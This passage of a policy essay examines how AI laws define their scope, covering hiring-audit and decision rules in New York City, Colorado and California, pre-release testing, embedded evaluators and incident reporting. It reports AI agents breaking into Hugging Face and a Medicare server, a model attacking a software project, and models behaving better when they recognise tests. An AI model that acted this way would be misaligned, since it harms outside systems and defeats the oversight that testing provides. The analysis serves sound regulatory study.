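| A popular companion built on a modest model slowly makes its users lonelier | Missed | Missed | Covered only if the company is large |
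| A shop connects 200 small agents, which learn to cheat from one another | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A law that applied when *any* of the tests was met would cover most of the cases in these rows, whereas the state laws require two at once for their main duties. More companies would be unsure whether the law covered them, though a firm far below the compute and spending thresholds would only have to consider the capability test.

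Even this combined law would not cover the shop. The shop's hazard comes from how an ordinary business has connected ordinary agents, so covering it would require a rule on running agents in groups, regardless of the agents' size or who made them.

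## Would rules about decisions avoid the need to define AI?

A law can also impose duties whenever software helps to decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a benefit, regardless of how the software works. In 2020, UK regulators replaced cancelled school exams with grades from an algorithm based on decades-old statistical methods. O'Shaughnessy recalls that students and parents protested and senior civil servants resigned. Lawyers could argue at length over whether that algorithm "infers" under the EU's definition, but a law about decisions would cover it because it determined people's grades.

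New York City, Colorado and California have all tried this design. None of them needs an exact definition of AI, but each has had to specify how large a part software must play in a decision before the law applies, which has proved almost as hard.

### New York City's hiring law

The law that set up New York City's task force on automated decision systems covered algorithms used "to make or assist in making decisions", and it set no lower limit on how much assistance counted. A spreadsheet formula that totals an applicant's points assists in making a decision, so the agency that worried about spreadsheets had read the text correctly.

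Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023, is much narrower. It covers only hiring and promotion, and only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. An employer that uses such a tool must tell candidates, have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

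impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool puts forward 50% of the men and 40% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

The city still partly defined the technology. The tool must come from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and under the city's rules a computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights. The rules define "substantially" to mean that an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

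Employers can arrange their hiring to stay outside this test. If a company gives an automated video assessment 40% of the weight, and an interview and references 30% each, the law applies. If it instead uses two automated scores at 35% each and an interview at 30%, neither score outweighs every other criterion. The company can then argue that the law covers neither tool, even though software determines 70% of the result.

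For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially" assist anyone. The share of covered employers that had published an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if the law covered all 391, to 100%, if it covered only those 18. Outsiders can't tell where in that range the true figure lies, because the facts that determine whether the law applies are inside each company.

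The city had the power to ask, but it found little. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints, but complaints are a poor guide to violations because few candidates know that software scored them. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline also did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

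### Colorado replaces "AI" with "technology"

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 combined a definition of AI with a test about decisions. It defined an AI system, in almost the same words as the EU's definition, as one that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs. A system was high-risk if it "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan or housing. Developers and the organisations using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

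Lawmakers delayed the Act's start from February to June 2026, then repealed it before anyone had to comply. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the change followed growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

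The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), whether or not it infers. ADMT is technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Most duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.

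A definition this wide needs exceptions. The Act lists fourteen kinds of technology that do not count as ADMT: anti-malware, anti-virus software, calculators, databases, data storage, firewalls, domain registration, website loading, networking, spam and robocall filters, spell-checkers, web caching, web hosting and some spreadsheets. A spreadsheet is exempt only if it requires human analysis and does not use "machine learning, foundation models, or large language models".

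The spreadsheet exception brings back the problem the new definition was supposed to remove. Spreadsheet programs can fit a regression to past cases with a built-in function. The Act doesn't define machine learning, so a lender that scores borrowers this way faces much the same question as the rheumatology researchers who couldn't tell whether their regression was AI under EU law.

The exclusion of "calculators" is even odder. The 2024 Act also excluded them, but not if they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The new Act excludes them without that condition. A court would probably take the word to mean a general office tool, like the others on the list, and not a program that works out somebody's benefits. But a benefits agency could argue that its program is a calculator, and nothing in the text directly rules that out.

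The Act also makes exceptions for certain activities. It doesn't count fraud prevention as a consequential decision, so it might exclude a system like Michigan's MiDAS, which harmed people by wrongly accusing them of fraud. The Act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but its main duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", which is an awkward description of a state agency.

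Lawyers disagree about whether the new law reaches further than the old one. The law firm Mintz thinks "materially influence" is broader than "substantial factor", as reported in PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which discusses the proposal behind the Act, calls the new test a higher bar. The wording favours Mondaq's view. Under the 2024 Act, an output only had to assist in a decision and be *capable* of altering it, whereas now it must affect the outcome, as the law firm ZwillGen also points out. But Mintz is right that the new law covers more kinds of technology. A points table written by hand was probably outside the 2024 Act and can fall within the new one.

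The duties are lighter. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes that the new law drops mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. An organisation's main remaining duties are to give notice that it uses ADMT and, if a decision goes against someone, to explain the technology's role within 30 days. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

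The explanation could be useful. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a landlord who demands a larger deposit because of a risk score to disclose the score, say 82 out of 100, and the personal data behind it. Citing "internal standards" would not be enough, and the notice would have to identify any inference that led to the decision. A similar rule in Australia might have required Robodebt's letters to disclose that the fortnightly incomes were averages. The right to correct data is weaker because it does not cover predictions or scores. The tenant could correct an error in her rental history but could not dispute the score it was given.

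### What counts as influence?

For an output to "materially influence" a decision under the Act, it must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision and affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the options. Trivial and clerical uses don't count. In its August *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between a broad and a narrow reading of "de minimis".

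On the broad reading, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". A factor with more impact than that counts even if other factors played a larger part. On the narrow reading, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", as may be the case when other information played a significantly larger role. "Substantial factor" was the key phrase in the repealed Act, but it has a different meaning here. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, expects the narrow reading to make it easier for organisations to put a technology outside the Act.

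A company might average an automated score with the scores of three interviewers, giving each a quarter of the weight. The August draft rules use a very similar case, also with equal weights, as an example of a decision that the employer must explain to a rejected candidate. But on the narrow reading, the company could call the automated score de minimis, or trifling, because the interviewers together have three times its weight. Few people would call a quarter of a decision trifling, so the broad reading fits the statute's words better.

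Under both versions, an output such as a score or ranking is presumed influential if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen information, and the decision agrees with it. The organisation can then produce evidence to the contrary. On the broad reading, it could show that the manager recorded her own judgment before she saw the score. On the narrow reading, it could show that a manager with the necessary knowledge and authority reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the decision.

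Business groups wanted a narrower test. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that in October the department chose the narrow reading for its revised draft. The Chamber welcomed that choice but still objected to the presumption. It thinks the presumption treats correlation as causation, because a reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software will trigger it.

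The arithmetic partly supports the Chamber. Suppose a manager and a program each reject 70 of 100 applicants, and neither influences the other. If their choices are statistically independent, they will agree on about 58% of the applicants (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If both are good at spotting strong candidates, they will agree more often. Agreement is therefore poor evidence that the program influenced the manager.

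EPIC, a privacy organisation, commented with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay that organisations could already use some of the rules' provisions to evade responsibility. The narrow reading gives these groups reason to worry. A manager who sees a score of 31 out of 100 before reading an application may find faults she would otherwise have overlooked. Her file will show a review of substantial information that supports the decision, just as it would if she had ignored the score. Michigan's fraud cases showed that a human review on file doesn't prove anyone properly checked the software's answer.

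A company could measure the score's influence by hiding the score from managers for a random half of the applicants. If managers reject 50% of low-scoring applicants when the score is hidden and 80% when they can see it, the score is causing at least 30 extra rejections per 100 low scorers. But nobody can tell which of the 80 rejected people would otherwise have got through, and the Act gives its rights to individuals. A presumption is a crude but reasonable answer, because the employer holds the records and the applicant has nothing to prove her case with.

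The Chamber also wants the rules to exempt tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as "if-then" cut-offs, because such tools exercise no discretion of their own. With that exemption, the law's coverage would again depend on the technology used to make a decision. It would exclude most rule-based systems, as the proposal to focus on emergent hazards recommends, but the Chamber's reason is unrelated to how much a tool affects people. A cut-off that rejects every applicant below a certain score determines the outcome more completely than a ranking that a manager may ignore.

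### The lawsuit and the start date

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 Act in April 2026, and that enforcement was suspended in October while the case went on. The suspension has little effect before January, since the new Act applies only to decisions made from then. Other evidence suggests that the state still expects organisations to comply on time. In its October letter, the Chamber quotes the department as planning to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and complains that this promise isn't binding. Business groups at the October hearing objected to the tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Politicians have also been slow to notice the change of law. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI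 laws over ideology*, reported that a federal proposal in July singled out the repealed Act.

Even without a court case, enforcement will probably be thin. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and until 2030 most organisations will get 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. For the first financial year, lawmakers gave the department $46,190, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. New York City's experience doesn't suggest this is enough for a law covering employers, lenders, landlords and insurers across a state.

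### California looks for a human

California's ADMT regulations, made under its privacy law, also start to apply to decisions on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's Act. In California, technology counts as ADMT only if a business uses it to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, that is, to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

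A business that meets all three is exempt from the rules, however strongly the software affects its choices. Colorado has no such blanket exemption, but the narrow reading of "de minimis" relies on similar evidence about knowledge, review and authority. The department's October draft therefore moved the state towards California's approach.

The two laws also differ in scope. California's rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make most of their money by selling or sharing such information. Colorado's Act covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits. It also covers decisions on insurance and public benefits, which California's rules leave out. But where California's rules apply, they give people more protection. Businesses must usually let people opt out of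 the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result, and their advance notice must describe how the technology works.

### Three ways to hire a shop assistant

The manager of a large shop has one vacancy and 20 applicants. She reads every application, consults software and hires the applicant who comes out best in its output. The software could be a spreadsheet that adds up points with weights she chose herself, a model trained on past hires that ranks the applicants, or a chatbot that summarises each application in a paragraph. If the employer is large enough to be covered by California's rules, the laws would probably treat the three systems as follows.

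| | Spreadsheet score | Learned ranking | Chatbot summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Not covered | Covered if it outweighs every other criterion | Probably not covered |
| Colorado, 2024 Act (repealed) | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Colorado, 2026 Act | Not covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this | Not covered if the tool only summarises |
| California | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

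The answers change if she has 200 applicants and reads only the 20 at the top of the list. Nobody would consider anything but the software's output for the other 180, so New York City and California would cover the learned ranking. California might also cover the spreadsheet, and Colorado's exemption for spreadsheets that "require human analysis" would be in doubt. New York City would still not cover the spreadsheet because a person chose its weights.

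The spreadsheet's formula loses Colorado's spreadsheet exemption if a programmer moves it to a web page. The weights and scores stay the same, but the program now generates a score with computation, so the Act can apply. The EU's definition would exclude both versions because a person wrote the rules. In Colorado, a program's legal status therefore depends on the type of file rather than on who chose the weights.

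Of the three, the chatbot summary is the hardest to justify leaving out, because it is the only one that runs on an advanced system and the only one whose mistakes nobody could predict from reading its rules or weights. Suppose an applicant explains over half a page that she left her last job to care for her father, and the summary says only that she left after eight months. If the manager reads nothing else, she may be rejected because of that sentence. Colorado nevertheless exempts tools used "solely to summarize" or organise information for human review. California's rules generally cover less, but they seem to apply here because a manager who reads only the summary hasn't analysed any other relevant information.

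A separate clause may limit Colorado's exemption. It protects summaries only if they contain no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision, and the department's August notice defines "other inference" to include an opinion or characterisation. A chatbot can turn a fact, such as "left after eight months", into a characterisation, such as "has trouble staying in a job", unprompted, and the manager may not notice that her tool is no longer exempt. If she asks the chatbot whom to interview, its answer is a recommendation, and the presumption applies. Even then, the chatbot's developer owes her no documentation unless it marketed or configured the product for such decisions.

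### Harm without a decision

Laws about decisions rely on people knowing that a decision went against them. That suits a refused loan or a cut in benefits, but it can miss a pattern across many decisions. If a ranking tool rejects a woman in Colorado, she may learn her score and the data behind it, but she won't learn that the tool selects women at 0.80 times the rate for men. That pattern appears only when someone compares everyone's results. New York City's audits make that comparison, and the impact assessments in Colorado's 2024 Act could have looked for it too. The 2026 Act requires neither audits nor impact assessments. State discrimination law still applies, but a person has to suspect discrimination before she can use it.

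Other societal hazards involve no such decision. Colorado's Act expressly excludes advertising, search and content moderation from consequential decisions, although these systems affect what whole populations see and believe. A companion chatbot can also slowly make its users lonelier without making a consequential decision about them. Colorado passed a separate Chatbot Safety Act in 2026, which the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page summarises. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence, and have procedures for users at risk of suicide. To write that law, the legislature had to describe a type of technology. California likewise has SB 53 for the most powerful models alongside its rules on decisions.

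This design fits advanced agents even less well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody had applied for a job, a loan or a benefit, so there was no adverse outcome to explain within 30 days, and no one at Hugging Face could have asked for a human to reconsider.

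## How can regulators find hazards that are not yet on any list?

Laws about decisions start from a result that somebody can complain about, but an emergent hazard may do serious damage before any such result appears, so somebody has to look for it. Developers and regulators can imagine what might go wrong, test a model before release, monitor it in use, report incidents and investigate their causes. The EU and California now require developers of the most advanced models to do parts of this. Most of the work happens inside the companies, and it works much better for sudden accidents than for harm that builds up slowly.

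### Imagining what could go wrong

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk, so what they must look for depends on how the Act defines that term. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition, which has three conditions. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and sell the results.

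The word "actual" lets the definition cover emergent hazards that nobody foresaw, though perhaps only after somebody has suffered from them. A provider can argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen a certain harm, but that argument stops working once the harm has happened.

Providers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The full text of its main chapter on dangerous models, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out how a provider should identify risks:

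1. The provider lists risks that could come from its model, starting from the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition. It has to consider forecasts, research, past incidents, near misses and anything relevant that the EU's AI Office has told it.
2. It analyses each risk. It asks, for example, whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities or its number of users, how fast the harm could happen, and whether anyone could reverse it.
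3. It decides which of these risks meet the Act's definition.
4. It adds four risks whatever the analysis shows: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
5. It writes scenarios for every risk it has identified.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers carry out the wider process before releasing or significantly updating a model, and repeat it until every identified risk is acceptable.

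The third step can remove hazards that a regulator would want a provider to find. Suppose a provider suspects that its chatbot makes regular users lonelier. The code mentions public mental health as an example, so this risk belongs on the first list. But if a much weaker chatbot would have the same effect, the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and the provider can drop it and still follow the code. Even if the provider keeps the risk, the rules are looser than for the four compulsory risks, for which it must define measurable tiers of danger.

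Uuk and colleagues searched more widely, finding 1,452 distinct documents on large-scale harm from AI. Three researchers screened these independently, and 86 met the criteria. From those, the team drew up 13 categories of risk and 50 possible sources. Five of the categories (control, warfare, security, information and democracy) roughly correspond to the four compulsory risks. A provider has to pursue each of the other eight, which include economic disruption, environmental damage and the concentration of power, only if it survives the third step.

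The review produced a good, long checklist, but a literature review can only find risks that somebody has already written about. This one was narrower still, because it searched for phrases such as "catastrophic risk" and "societal harm". It would have missed a psychologist's account of something odd in her patients' use of chatbots if she hadn't used such a phrase. The team also read the papers quickly for this first version and did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible.

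Listing a hazard does not prevent it, either. The code's 2025 appendix of possible causes includes models "colluding" with one another and "lawlessness", meaning acting without reasonable regard for the law. About a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face together. People had anticipated both causes, but that did not let anyone predict where or when they would combine.

The experts who led the chapter's drafting worried that EU officials had no time to imagine new hazards. In a statement published with the code, they wrote that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They asked for a foresight unit of people with strong technical records, and for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

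### Testing before release

Most tests of a model check for something specific, such as whether it can find a software flaw. The code also requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore what a model does to discover "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The code treats 20 working days as enough for most kinds of test. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the provider has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

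In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 98% thought them technically feasible. These are opinions, so they do not show how many unknown hazards an audit finds.

Arithmetic suggests that it will miss the rare ones. If a model does something dangerous in a share *p* of its tasks, and testers run *n* independent tasks, then

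chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an agent attacks an outside computer in one task out of 100,000. Testers who run 10,000 tasks have less than a 10% chance of seeing an attack, and they would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance. Once customers give the agent ten million tasks a day, it will attack about 100 times daily. Testers can improve their odds by focusing on situations that seem likely to provoke an attack, but to do that they need some idea of what they are looking for.

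Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also more often said that they were in a test. The improvement is therefore hard to interpret. Imagine a model that attacks in 20% of cases it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests:

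recognises half of all tests: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

recognises nine in ten: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%

The measured rate falls by almost two-thirds, although the model is just as dangerous in real use. Not all of the Institute's evidence fits this pattern, because assuring Mythos 5 that its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower its attack rate.

More realistic tests would be harder for a model to recognise, and under the code testers are meant to give a model the tools it will have in practice. But realistic tests can be dangerous. The Institute's original test ran with internet access, which is how the model reached a real project, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also taking part in a test. Testers have to choose between a sealed environment, which a model may recognise as a test, and an open one, from which it can harm people outside the test.

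### Watching from inside and outside

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, much the same access as its own staff. It compared them to bank examiners, the officials who work inside a large bank to supervise it. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

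An evaluator inside the company can notice things that an outsider would not know to ask about. She may see an unreleased model, or hear an engineer complain that last week's agents did something strange. Placing evaluators inside companies is therefore the most promising of the new arrangements for finding unlisted hazards. But it is weaker than bank examination, because a bank examiner gets her powers from a statute and the bank can't choose who examines it. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires companies to host evaluators in this way, and those that volunteer are probably not the ones that most need watching.

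The code requires a provider to give enough outside evaluators free access to its most capable released model, including the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. But this access covers only released models, and agents inside a company can cause trouble long before release.

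Outside observers know much less than developers about the models but sometimes more about the harm. The public AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged as well as proven harms, so researchers can look for patterns across companies, but it includes only incidents that somebody has noticed and written about. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes how intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered a set of Russian influence campaigns that used generative AI. Gomez and her colleagues think that even perfect access to every developer's data would not have revealed the campaigns.

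Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed that every sector regulator study how AI agents would change its own field. An energy regulator could ask what happens when agents manage people's homes. If two million agents each switch on a 2-kilowatt heater in the same minute because electricity is cheap, demand jumps by 4 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. Each agent saves its owner money, and testing a single agent would not reveal the problem. A grid operator would recognize this hazard at once, even though an AI safety researcher might never think of it.

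Simple timers could cause the same surge. A regulator who starts from her own field doesn't need to ask whether the software learns, so Hadfield's approach avoids the trouble with definitions. It also covers the kind of interaction that caused the flash crash. But many sector regulators know little about AI, and some agents do damage in fields where nobody meant to use them.

### Reporting incidents

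When imagination, tests and monitoring all miss a hazard, its first sign is usually an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that incident reporting matters more for general-purpose models because new abilities may emerge after release and cause unanticipated kinds of incident. Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare already have incident reporting systems.

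The code covers models with systemic risk, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems such as software that assesses benefit claims, and SB 53 covers frontier models.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline once the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
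| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| Article 73 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

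The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that the code requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Article 73 will probably produce few reports for some time. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those in regulated products. The same package made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive the incident reports about them. That should help it spot a pattern that 27 national authorities would each have seen only in part.

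Gomez and colleagues found that the legal triggers miss many incidents. They developed eight criteria for deciding which incidents deserve wider attention, applied them to ten cases, and compared them with the laws. Most of the triggers require harm to have happened already. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only if harm follows, yet the developer may never learn what the thief did with them. The law's one exception to the harm requirement is for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

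The laws also treat each incident separately. In one of the ten cases, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images per hour. Millions of these images are a severe harm, even if each one might count as moderate by itself. EU rules for banks already deal with this problem by making firms add together computer failures that have the same cause.

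A more basic weakness is that every deadline in the table starts when the company finds out about a problem. A company that searches its records daily may have to report within a week, while one that never searches has nothing to report. The code partly addresses this with instructions for providers to monitor media reports, research and incident databases, and to tell users and other firms how to report a problem. But Gomez and her co-authors point out that developers are often the only ones who can see early signs of a hazard, and have the least reason to report them.

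### Investigating the cause

After an incident is reported, an investigation has to establish whether it could happen again elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* text requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, and the authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures. The code calls for a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

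In both cases, the company investigates itself. Aviation has a better model, in which independent investigators study accidents and close calls to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The Omnibus has clarified the AI Office's power to inspect companies remotely and on site, so the EU could do something similar if it had the staff. METR's visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in shows that outsiders can learn a lot in a few days, but OpenAI set the terms of the visit.

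Near misses deserve the same treatment, because they reveal a hazard before anyone gets hurt. The code requires providers to consider near misses when they list risks and to include relevant patterns in serious incident reports. It sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own, and Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require such reports.

### A breach that took three months to reach the government

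An OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics, which led Australia to plan its frontier law. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events after the breach from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

Somebody had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare site and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

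OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the next afternoon. The news did not reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute until nine days after the e-mail.

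| What had to happen | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The public learned of the breach later that month. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September that the agent had reached both public and non-public files. According to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), the prime minister described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. The same article reports that three other government systems may have been affected.

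Monitoring the agent while it worked could have revealed the breach soonest, on 19 June itself. The failed attempt at the statistics agency was a near miss, and an alert then might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI evidently had the records, since it found the case in them weeks later. Embedded evaluators might have pressed it to search sooner, but their agreements date from the autumn. A handful of people also can't read billions of runs, so they would instead have had to check whether OpenAI's automatic monitoring worked.

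Services Australia also had a chance to detect the intrusion, which took place on its own server. The timeline contains no entry for the agency before OpenAI's e-mail, and its record with breaches was already poor. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a 2023 internal audit that found the agency was not finishing its assessments of data breaches within the legal limit of 30 days. A study of the kind Hadfield proposes might have prompted the agency to ask what research agents would do to its public websites, and a routine security test might then have found the flaw, though this is easier to say now than it would have been in May.

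A reporting deadline would have helped only with the second delay. Under the EU code's five-day rule, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. But the rule covers "serious" breaches, and a lawyer could argue that reading some program files isn't serious. The report would also have gone to the EU rather than the Australian government. SB 53 probably would not have required a report, since nobody died or was injured and the known facts don't include the agent deceiving OpenAI. Australia's planned duty to report rapidly will improve on what happened in 2026 only if the law also requires companies to look for incidents and gives them a contact they can reach at night.

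### Slow harm that has no incident

The Medicare breach happened on a particular morning, but Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks are usually cumulative, more like climate change than accidents. Nobody can report within five days that a population has become lonelier. Gomez and her co-authors call such harms "standing conditions": they are already happening, affect many people a little, and have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI's own figures, which they cite, indicate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that counts as an incident, it never ends, and incident reports would be so constant that they would be useless.

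One proposed solution is modeled on how banks handle fraud. They expect to lose some money to it and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A chatbot company could similarly agree with its regulator on how to define distress, measure it continuously, and report any abnormal rise.

Detecting a small rise in a rare problem takes a great deal of data. In a random sample of a million users, a rate of 0.07% means about 700 people, give or take 50 by chance, so an increase of a tenth, to 770, would stand out. In a sample of 10,000, the same increase would be from 7 people to 7.7, which nobody could detect. Only the companies have samples that are large enough. They currently publish only occasional research and define the problem in different ways, so their figures can't be combined.

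The choice of baseline also matters. If the rate of distress grows by 1% a month and the company compares each month with the last, no monthly increase will exceed a 5% tolerance, even though the rate will be 27% higher after two years. A fixed baseline would reveal that rise, but not any harm the chatbot was already doing when measurements began.

Even a clear rise would not show that the chatbot caused it. Distressed people may have started using it more, as in the studies of AI companions. A company could test this by giving a new feature to a random half of its users and comparing the two groups after six months. Companies routinely run experiments like this to see what keeps people using a product, and a regulator could require them to measure users' well-being too.

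An experiment on individuals can still miss a societal hazard. Suppose 20% of people are lonely in each of two similar towns, and half the residents of one town take up a companion chatbot. They go out less, so their friends see less of them, and loneliness in that town rises to 26% among users and non-users alike. Anyone who compares users with non-users there will find no difference and may conclude the chatbot is harmless. To see the harm, regulators would have to compare the two towns.

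Regulators could arrange such comparisons by having companies release a product in some regions a year before others, while public health agencies run the same survey in all of them. This would delay the product for some people who might benefit from it. None of the reporting or testing rules described here requires a staggered release, and it would have to begin early, because no comparison is possible once everybody has the product.

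Regulators may have no unaffected town to use as a comparison when they look for the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and his co-authors describe. A government could still track some of the things their argument depends on, such as the share of its revenue that comes from taxes on wages. A steep fall in that share would show that the state needed its citizens' work less than before, but not whether officials had started to treat them worse.

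## How can a law reach a hazard discovered after it was passed?

Finding a new hazard achieves little if no law lets anyone act on it. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why such laws tend to come too late. People cannot predict early on what a technology will do to society, and by the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

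Companion chatbots are an example of the Collingridge dilemma. A company with 10,000 users could redesign its chatbot in a week, but a sample that small can't reveal a modest rise in distress. With ten million users, the company could detect the rise, but by then many of them would be attached to the product and the company would depend on their subscriptions.

### Kolt's three gaps and five principles

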